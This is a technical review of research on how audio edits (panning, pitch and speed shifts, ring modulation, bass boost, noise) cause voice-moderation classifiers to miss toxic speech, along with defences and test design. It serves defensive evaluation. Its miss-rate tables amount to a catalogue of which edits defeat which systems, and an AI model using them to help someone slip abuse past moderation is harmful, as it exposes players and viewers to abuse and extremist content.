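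A more serious limitation is that the team tuned the edit settings with an automatic search, and the paper does not specify what the search optimised for. If it favoured settings that caused more misses, everyday edits of the same kind would cause fewer misses than the results show. A miss rate reported without a measure of how strong each edit was also can't show whether errors rise gradually or suddenly as an edit becomes stronger.

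Some of the edits differ from what their names suggest. The "echo" repeated a short piece of the clip instead of delaying the whole voice, so it may have masked words more like background talk does. The pitch shift used resampling, which can also change the speed. Results for these edits are therefore hard to compare with tests of speech recognisers.

The commercial services' EFRs cover only toxic clips, so a service that flagged everything would have had an EFR of 0%, and a lower flagging threshold gives a service an advantage. A fair comparison would also require each service's false-alarm rate on harmless speech with the same edits.

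The study used synthetic speech, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to voice chat. Real recordings may already contain some hesitation, shouting over other players or poor microphone quality that synthetic readings of written insults lack, so the same edit might make insults in them even harder to detect. But a service could also have more trouble with edited synthetic speech than with edited human speech. The study also cannot separate the effect of language from that of the service, because no commercial service received both English and Chinese clips.

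### Misses caused by panning

Panning moves a sound between the left and right channels of a stereo recording without changing the words. It caused no misses in eight of the 12 tests on commercial services. In the other four, which involved two services, miss rates ranged from 19.1% to 50.6%.

A recogniser that simply struggled with the words should not behave this way. A more likely cause is the step that turns stereo into the single channel most speech models expect. The usual method is to average the two:

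mono = (left + right) / 2

If a voice is in only one channel, averaging the two channels halves its amplitude, which makes it 6 dB quieter but keeps every word. If the software reads only one channel, it may receive a faint voice or none. The voice activity detector could also discard speech that has become too quiet.

The published results cannot confirm this explanation, but a developer could test it by submitting the same clips in stereo and as correctly mixed mono files. If the service misses toxic content only in the stereo files, the fault is in how it handles channels, and replacing the recogniser or the toxicity classifier would not fix it.

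### Other tests of moderation software

No independent team appears to have repeated the test by Wang and colleagues. The paper's references to Gladia's and Tencent's product pages date from January 2025, and speech recognition has improved considerably since then, so the services have probably changed. The rates are best treated as evidence of how the services could fail at that time.

In a smaller 2026 test, Kang and colleagues found that background noise had little effect. They mixed one of ten background recordings into spoken clips and ran the clips through two general audio-language models and their own moderation system, AudioGuard. Accuracy fell from 35.7% to 35.5% for one general model, from 28.9% to 27.4% for the other, and from 83.2% to 79.3% for AudioGuard.

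These figures count a verdict as correct only if the system identified both the risk in the words and the relevant feature of the voice, such as a child's voice or a celebrity's, so they are not miss rates. On clean clips, the general models judged the words correctly 93.4% and 84.6% of the time, so most of their failures must have come from the voice. If a clip was already marked wrong because of the voice, noise that also hid the words could not lower the score further. The small fall in accuracy could therefore hide a larger increase in missed content, especially for the general models.

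The noisy clips among VoiceSHIELD's misses also suggest that noise may contribute to misses, but the miss rate for noisy clips can't be calculated because Ranjan and colleagues do not report how many VoiceSHIELD caught. They have not yet measured its robustness to background noise, telephone compression, low-bitrate streaming or reverberation.

Commercial services can also miss toxic speech that has not been edited. When Ba and colleagues ran Yidun, NetEase's moderation service, on an older English test set of 2,035 clips, it flagged only 0.2% of the toxic ones. Its balanced accuracy of 49.97% implies that it flagged a similarly small share of the harmless clips. The service may be weak in English, or NetEase may define toxicity more narrowly than the people who labelled the dataset. A test based on seed clips would hardly be possible here, because it would exclude the roughly 998 of every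 1,000 toxic clips that Yidun missed before any editing. A low EFR therefore does not show that a service works well overall.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested text moderation on a far larger scale in *Lost in Moderation*, sending five million queries to five commercial services. All the services missed too much hate speech expressed in coded or indirect language and flagged too many harmless messages about minorities, including replies that opposed hate speech. Any audio service that passes its transcripts to a similar text classifier will have the same problems, even if its recogniser gets every word right.

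### Evidence from TikTok

The best independent evidence that people use such edits on a real platform comes from *The TikTok Caliphate* (Karo, Divon and Hallinan, 2026), a study of TikTok videos by supporters of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda. Between January and July 2024, the researchers used a research account to search for such videos and followed TikTok's recommendations to find more. They bookmarked over 300 and identified five ways the creators disguised their messages. One was to alter the sound or its title, for example by changing the speed or pitch of propaganda songs.

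This confirms that altered recordings of prohibited content circulate on TikTok, but not that the alterations caused the software to miss them. Karo and colleagues say they cannot tell how common or successful any of the methods was. By October 2025, only 25 of the bookmarked videos were still available. TikTok may have removed the others after a delay, or their creators may have deleted them.

A video with altered audio may stay online even if the edit didn't help it evade moderation. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025), a study of far-right use of TikTok sounds, found that very little hateful content disappeared, even when the hate was explicit in the audio or text. This may be because TikTok relies heavily on users to report violations. An altered song, like an unaltered one, could therefore stay online because nobody reported it.

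The purpose of an edit is also often unclear. Slowed songs with added reverberation are a popular genre on TikTok, and some people alter songs to avoid copyright detection. Song-matching software usually compares the sound of a clip with stored recordings, while toxicity software has to recognise what someone says. An edit that prevents a match may leave every word easy to transcribe, so we can infer little about missed abuse from evidence of copyright evasion.

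Some people avoid moderation without editing the sound. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that monitors extremism, reports in *The original sounds of terrorist leaders* that TikTok users who spread terrorist speeches often gave the audio a misleading or innocent title. Other users can add a sound to their own videos, so one mislabelled recording can spread widely. In the institute's sample, 230 further videos reused such sounds and gained 663,793 views.

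### How common the edits are

No published study gives the share of toxic voice messages, voice chat or videos that contain any of these edits. The research on TikTok targeted extremist videos and the pilot by Wang and colleagues targeted altered clips, so neither used a random sample of what people upload.

This makes it impossible to calculate how much harm the edits do on a platform. Suppose that a share q of the toxic clips a service would otherwise flag contain a certain edit. The share of these clips that the service misses because of the edit is

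added misses = q × EFR

With an EFR of 50%, the edit would cause additional misses on 0.5% of the clips if 1% of them contained it, and on 10% if 20% did. Laboratory tests estimate the EFR but not q, the share of clips that contain the edit. Without q, a platform cannot tell whether to focus on edited speech or on the violations it already misses in ordinary recordings.

Researchers have studied evasion in text chat in more detail because they can read the messages. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) examined how users changed their language after the platform repeatedly masked their messages, using a manual review of 12,612 messages from 94 users. The study does not give a rate for the whole platform because the researchers chose users who were especially likely to try to evade moderation.

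An equivalent study of voice would need recordings of what people said after a warning, and few people outside the platforms have access to those. To estimate how common edited violations are, a platform could have people listen to a random sample of its audio, including clips the software passed, and note the violations and any audible edits. The sample would have to be large because most voice chat is harmless. If 1% of clips were toxic and 1% of those contained an edit, 10,000 random clips would include one edited violation on average.

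## Defences and what they cost

Nobody knows how common violations are in edited audio, so platforms have reason to start with defences that are cheap or that also help with ordinary recordings. Software can correct a recording before the model processes it, compare the model's results for several versions of the same clip, or use a model trained on edited speech. People can review some of what the software misses.

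### Channels and volume

Handling stereo correctly is probably the defence with the least overhead. Averaging the left and right channels preserves a voice panned to one side and adds negligible delay, but the third version of the Roblox classifier uses only the first channel of a stereo file, according to its model card. That suits voice chat, which is usually mono, but a developer who runs the open model on videos should average the channels first.

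Averaging works less well when the channels contain different sounds. If a voice is on the left and equally loud music is on the right, the mixture has a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 dB, even though the left channel contains only the voice. The software could score the left channel, the right channel and the average separately and keep the highest score, but this triples the computation and makes it more likely to flag a harmless clip.

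Volume levelling multiplies the whole clip by one number:

y(t) = x(t) · (target level / measured level)

Levelling restores the 6 dB that a panned voice loses in averaging. It should come before the voice activity detector, which might otherwise discard quiet speech. It amplifies noise as much as speech, so it does not improve the SNR. It also does not correct changes of speed, pitch or frequency balance. In live chat, the software has to estimate the level from the last few seconds.

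No published experiment appears to measure how many misses these steps prevent. The best argument for them is that panning caused misses at two of the commercial services Wang and colleagues tested.

### Correcting speed and pitch

Moderation software could undo a speed-up by slowing the recording by the same factor, but it has to estimate that factor from the speech. Eight syllables a second might be a calm speaker played at 1.6 times normal speed or an excited speaker played at normal speed. Slowing the excited speaker's recording could cause new errors, since recognisers also do worse on slowed speech. In live chat, the software must also collect enough speech to estimate the rate, which adds delay.

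Researchers have developed similar corrections for pitch to identify disguised speakers. *When Automatic Voice Disguise Meets Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) gives the general form:

x̂ = f⁻¹(y; α̂)

Here y is the altered recording, α̂ is the estimated strength of the edit, f⁻¹ reverses the edit and x̂ is the restored voice. *PSVRF* (2022) estimates the shift without a recording of the original voice, then uses neural networks to rebuild the sound. Neither method was designed for moderation, and a network that rebuilds speech might change some of the words.

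*Zero-Shot KWS for Children's Speech using Layer-Wise Features from SSL Models* (Kutum, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tests both correcting the input and changing the training data. The researchers trained a system on adult speech and used it to find keywords in children's speech. They either altered the children's recordings to sound more adult or added altered adult recordings to the training data. The table shows their results for 30 keywords. A perfect system scores 1, a system that never reports a keyword scores 0, and false alarms can push the score below 0.

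| Feature altered | Score with altered test recordings | Score with altered copies added to training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.91 | −1.91 |
| Formants | −1.97 | −0.45 |
| Pitch | −1.56 | −0.41 |
| Speaking rate | −1.52 | −0.24 |

Changing the training data helped much more than correcting the recordings, but even the best of these systems did worse than one that reported nothing. Features from a pretrained wav2vec 2.0 model raised the score to 0.69, so a better speech model helped more than either approach. The researchers applied the same correction to every child's recordings, so accurately estimating the correction for each recording might work better.

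A model can also adapt to fast speech without altering the recording. *MMS-LLaMA* (2025) describes a recogniser that uses sound and lip movements. The recogniser estimates the speaking rate and passes more vectors per second to its language model when the speech is fast. A wrong estimate leaves the recording intact, but the extra vectors cannot restore detail that the edit removed.

Another approach makes the model indifferent to resampling. On a logarithmic frequency axis,

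log(r · f) = log r + log f

so resampling by a factor r moves the whole frequency pattern by the same distance. The detector in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* slides its learned pattern along this axis and keeps the best match. However, it first averages the sound over time, which would destroy the order of the sounds in a word. The method also does not address time-stretching.

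Platforms can find altered copies of known recordings without recognising the words. *Applicability and Generalization of Audio Fingerprinting Methods to Speech* (2026) tested programs that match speech clips with stored originals. After small pitch shifts, one program still found 97% to 98% of the clips, while another found almost none. Matching could catch a reposted extremist speech, but not a new insult, because there would be no stored original to match.

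### Comparing several versions of a clip

A service can check a clip as received and again after a small change, such as slowing it or reducing noise. If the verdicts differ, the service can flag the clip or send it to a reviewer. This could help with any edit that the change partly reverses.

The usual way to combine the results is to average them. *AMAuT* (2025), which describes a general audio classifier, gives the formula

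average score = (f(x) + f(x₁) + … + f(x_A)) / (A + 1)

where f is the classifier, x is the original clip and x₁ to x_A are its altered copies. Averaging reduces random errors, but it can hide an insult that only one version reveals. Scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 average 0.6, so a system with a threshold of 0.7 would miss the clip. Keeping the highest score would catch it.

Using the highest score also produces more false alarms. If the software flags 1% of harmless clips in each of three versions, the combined rate is between 1% and 3%, depending on how much the errors overlap. The Roblox model card reports that 68.5% of the classifier's flags in English are correct at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which implies that about 3% of the test clips were toxic. If the false-alarm rate rose to 3% and the classifier caught the same share of toxic clips, only about 42% of its flags would be correct.

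The amount of computation rises with the number of versions of a clip that a model processes. The synthetic-speech detector in *A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5* (2026) averages its results for five windows from each clip, so it has to process five inputs. With enough processors, a service can run them in parallel and avoid most of the delay. Averaging requires no extra training, but *Exploring Train and Test-Time Augmentations for Audio-Language Learning* (2022) reports that plain averaging brings only limited gains.

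Comparing transcripts can show which ones are reliable, but strict comparison rejects many clips. In *Transcribing Children's Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) accepted an automatic transcript only if it exactly matched the text that a Dutch child was supposed to read. At least 98.3% of the accepted transcripts were correct. But only 42.0% of clips from a quiet dataset and 18.1% from a noisy one passed, partly because the children often misread the text.

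Moderators have no correct transcript to check against, so they would have to compare automatic transcripts with each other. If they required exact agreement, they might have to review most noisy clips. Comparing only the toxicity verdicts, or only the words that affect them, would produce fewer disagreements.

Transcripts can agree and still be wrong. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) warns that recognisers may replace rare words with common ones in poor audio, and often transcribe only the louder of two speakers. The transcripts of every version of a clip could therefore miss the same slur. Different recognisers may make more varied errors. *ManaTTS Persian* (2024) used several imperfect recognisers to match recordings with known text. The method still rejected at most 9 of 151 segments when artificial errors were added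 to the recognisers' output.

### Training on edited speech

Augmentation adds edited copies of clips to a model's training data. It can address any edit that developers can simulate and adds no delay when the model is in use. However, it requires more training and may cause more false alarms.

Speed augmentation has long been standard in speech recognition, but usually over a narrow range. *Data Techniques For Online End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2020) used 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 times normal speed, which lowered the error rate for individual speech sounds from 23.7% to 21.7%. *Data Augmentation with Locally-time Reversed Speech for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) notes that using all three speeds triples the training set. A recogniser trained this way may still do poorly on speech at 1.5 times normal speed, which most listeners can follow.

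In 2018, Narayanan and colleagues found that training a speech recogniser on compressed audio removed most of the extra errors caused by low-bitrate MP3, but not those caused by AAC. They compared a version trained with MP3 and AAC compression to one trained without it. At 23 kbps, MP3 raised the word error rate (WER) by 3.1 percentage points without this training and by 0.6 with it. AAC at the same bitrate raised it by 1.3 points without the training and 1.4 with it.

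Errors also fell on Opus and a Bluetooth codec, which were absent from the training data, but they fell by about as much on uncompressed speech, so this is weak evidence that training on some codecs protects against others. Noise training had a clearer benefit, cutting the word error rate on noisy dictation from 30.6% to 12.3% while the rate on clean dictation barely changed, from 7.7% to 7.8%.

More recently, Kang and colleagues trained a text classifier on transcripts containing typical speech recognition errors, which they produced by turning training texts into synthetic speech and transcribing it automatically. The classifier's accuracy rose from 90.2% to 93.6% on one set of spoken clips and from 93.2% to 95.9% on another. This training could help when a recogniser garbles part of a sentence, but not when it replaces the only toxic word with a harmless one.

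### Retraining Roblox's classifier

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on augmentation for moderation. They trained Roblox's open voice safety classifier further on edited clips. For most edits, they had 100 insulting, 100 sexual and 100 harmless clips, and used 20% for training and 20% for testing. Most rates in the table therefore come from 20 clips, so one clip changes a rate by five percentage points. The rates for pitch shifts come from 40 clips.

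| Edit | Insults missed, before → after (%) | Sexual clips missed, before → after (%) | Harmless clips flagged, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed change | 25 → 0 | 50 → 5 | 0 → 0 |
| Panning | 20 → 0 | 35 → 10 | 0 → 0 |
| Pitch shift | 60 → 7.5 | 77.5 → 2.5 | 0 → 7.5 |
| Added noise | 35 → 0 | 60 → 10 | 0 → 0 |
| Volume compression | 20 → 0 | 35 → 10 | 0 → 0 |
| Ring modulation | 95 → 5 | 100 → 15 | 5 → 10 |
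| Bass boost | 100 → 40 | 100 → 5 | 0 → 0 |
| Tremolo | 40 → 5 | 80 → 10 | 5 → 5 |
| Distortion | 60 → 5 | 65 → 0 | 0 → 5 |
| Echo | 20 → 0 | 60 → 5 | 0 → 5 |
| Reverberation | 35 → 5 | 50 → 10 | 5 → 0 |

Before retraining, the 22 miss rates ranged from 20% to 100%. Afterwards, 20 of them were 10% or lower. But the paper's claim of "nearly 0%" is too strong, since the retrained model still missed 40% of the insults with boosted bass. It also wrongly flagged 8 of 240 harmless clips, up from 3, including 10% of those with ring modulation.

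Some of the improvement probably had little to do with edits. Panning and volume compression caused almost no misses in the team's earlier test of an academic model, but the original model missed 20% of insults and 35% of sexual clips after these edits. The earlier test used only seed clips, whereas the retraining test apparently also included clips that the model missed without any edit. Further training may have taught the model to recognise the kinds of toxic sentences in the dataset.

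The published results do not include unedited clips, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better handling of edits. For example, if the original model missed 35% of the unedited sexual clips, speeding them up added only 15 percentage points to its miss rate.

The training and test clips also had the same kinds of edits, so the experiment does not show how the model would handle an unfamiliar edit. The paper does not say whether the researchers kept all edited versions of a sentence in the same set. If they did not, the model could have learned some of the test sentences during training.

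The mix of training clips may also have made the model more likely to flag any clip, toxic or not, much as lowering the threshold would. Two thirds of the main training clips were toxic, a far higher share than in ordinary voice chat. Comparing the old and new models at the same false-alarm rate would show how much retraining helped.

### Combining a transcript with the sound

A system can transcribe speech and analyse the sound separately, then flag a clip if either path detects a violation. If the two paths make independent errors,

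miss rate = m₁ · m₂

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the paths' miss rates and f₁ and f₂ their false-alarm rates. Paths that miss 20% and 30% of violations would together miss only 6%. If each has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the combined rate is about 2%. An edit that damages both paths would make their errors coincide more often, so the true miss rate would probably be higher than 6%.

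AudioGuard, which Kang and colleagues published in April 2026, also has two paths. SoundGuard looks for features of the sound, such as a child's voice, a public figure's voice or gunfire. ContentGuard transcribes the speech with Whisper and checks the text for 15 kinds of risk. A rule can use just one path, or it can require both to exceed their thresholds, for example to detect sexual content in a child's voice.

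This design detects more kinds of violation, but SoundGuard does not score insulting words, so it cannot catch an insult that Whisper fails to transcribe. When a rule requires both paths, a failure in either one causes a miss.

The team's benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, has 13,535 English clips and further material in 16 other languages. Kang and colleagues based its categories on the policies of more than 20 platforms. They included harmless clips with alarming words or sounds, and chose unsafe clips that transcript-only moderation had missed. The table compares AudioGuard with audio-language models. Average accuracy covers seven tests, three from AudioSafetyBench and four from other benchmarks. For an answer to count as correct, a model generally has to judge both the words and the sound correctly.

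| System | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy on words alone, AudioSafetyBench speech (%) | Delay per clip (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 87.1 | 93.6 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 74.0 | 93.4 | 3.2 |
| GPT-Audio | 67.2 | 84.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 57.5 | 82.4 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3n | 52.4 | 80.1 | 0.8 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 49.9 | 52.3 | 1.0 |

AudioGuard was the most accurate overall, mainly because it was better at recognising voices and other sounds. At judging the words, it was almost level with Gemini 3. The delays are hard to compare because AudioGuard ran on a local processor, while the times for Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio include sending audio over the internet.

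Some of the accuracy figures are also inconsistent. In one test, AudioGuard classified both sound and words correctly for 89.0% of clips, but SoundGuard alone classified the sound correctly for only 79.0%. If both figures come from the same clips, accuracy on sound and words together cannot be higher than accuracy on sound alone.

AudioGuard was tested against only one ordinary edit, added background noise, so its resistance to changes in speed, pitch or file compression is unknown. Its average accuracy on AudioSafetyBench fell from 86.6% with thresholds of 0.5 to 80.9% at 0.7 and 40.4% at 0.9, which suggests that edits that lower its scores could also reduce its accuracy.

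### Human review and user reports

Human reviewers can catch violations hidden by any edit that leaves the speech intelligible, including edits the developers did not expect. They can also replay a clip, slow it down or listen to the rest of the conversation. But human review is slow, and live abuse has usually reached its target before anyone reviews it.

Roblox automates much of its moderation but still uses human moderators. Roblox (2024) says its automated tools have become more accurate than people at simple, repetitive tasks. In a 2025 talk, its developers explained why they keep people involved (PC Gamer, *'Humans still surpass machines'*; VideoGamer, *Roblox’s AI listens in, but humans still rule Voice Chat moderation*). Roblox published no figures for edited speech with either statement.

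Reviewing even a tiny share of voice chat takes many people. At Roblox's peak of 10,000 requests a second, sending 0.1% of clips to reviewers would give them ten clips a second. If each clip took 30 seconds to review, 300 people would have to work at once. A service can reduce the load by selecting only clips that score just below the threshold or whose versions get different verdicts, but it will then miss violations with very low scores.

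False alarms also create work because players appeal against them, according to a representative of the game studio Hi-Rez on a page by Unity, which sells the moderation tool Safe Voice. The studio reports that it cut false alarms by 90% after adjusting the tool's filters, partly because most of the profanity the tool flagged had not required action. Roblox limits the harm of a wrong flag by starting with a warning.

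User reports can reveal content that both software and reviewers missed. Roblox told Fox News that users are often the first to notice new trends, though it was discussing a system for avatars, text and virtual environments. Reports depend on a listener who objects, so they are least useful when everyone in a group welcomes the content.

The number of reports is also a poor measure of missed violations. Roblox says US abuse reports per hour of speech fell by more than 50% after it introduced its voice classifier and warnings. Abuse may have declined, but users may also have reported less because they saw the system acting on its own.

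### Testing a defence

A reliable test begins with unedited clips. The tester submits each clip twice to see how often the system's verdict changes by chance, and records how many toxic clips the system misses. Clips that the system flags both times can serve as seed clips, but the tester should also report the miss rate for all toxic clips.

Each edit needs its own test at several strengths. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* found that no detector of synthetic speech performed well on every kind of edit, so a single average could hide a serious weakness. *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (2026) offers a useful test design. It varied speech rate by nine factors from 0.5 to 2.0, including 1.0, at which the software processed the recording without changing its speed.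 This revealed any damage from the processing itself.

Listeners should write down the words they hear at each strength of the edit and judge whether the clip is still toxic. They should also hear harmless clips with the same edits, mixed in at random.

Testers should also run the system on harmless clips with the same edits as the toxic ones, including news reports and friendly conversations that contain sensitive words. To compare two systems, testers set each system's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on one set of clips, then measure misses and false alarms on another. They should also measure each system's delay and how much computation it uses, on the same equipment.

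If the defence involves training, the tester should keep some kinds of edit out of the training data. For example, developers could train a model on changes of speed and added noise, then test it on echo. The tester should also keep all versions of a sentence, and preferably all recordings of a speaker, together in either the training set or the test set.

Results also need confidence intervals. Liu and colleagues calculated theirs by drawing 1,000 random samples from their test results. If the test includes several versions of each sentence, the tester should draw all versions of a sentence together, because they are likely to produce similar errors.

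Small tests can make a defence look perfect. If a system misses none of n independent clips, the true miss rate could still be as high as about

3 / n

with 95% confidence. For 20 clips, the limit is about 15%, so the zeros in the retraining experiment do not show that the problem is solved. A test would need about 300 clips without a miss to support a claim that the rate is below 1%.
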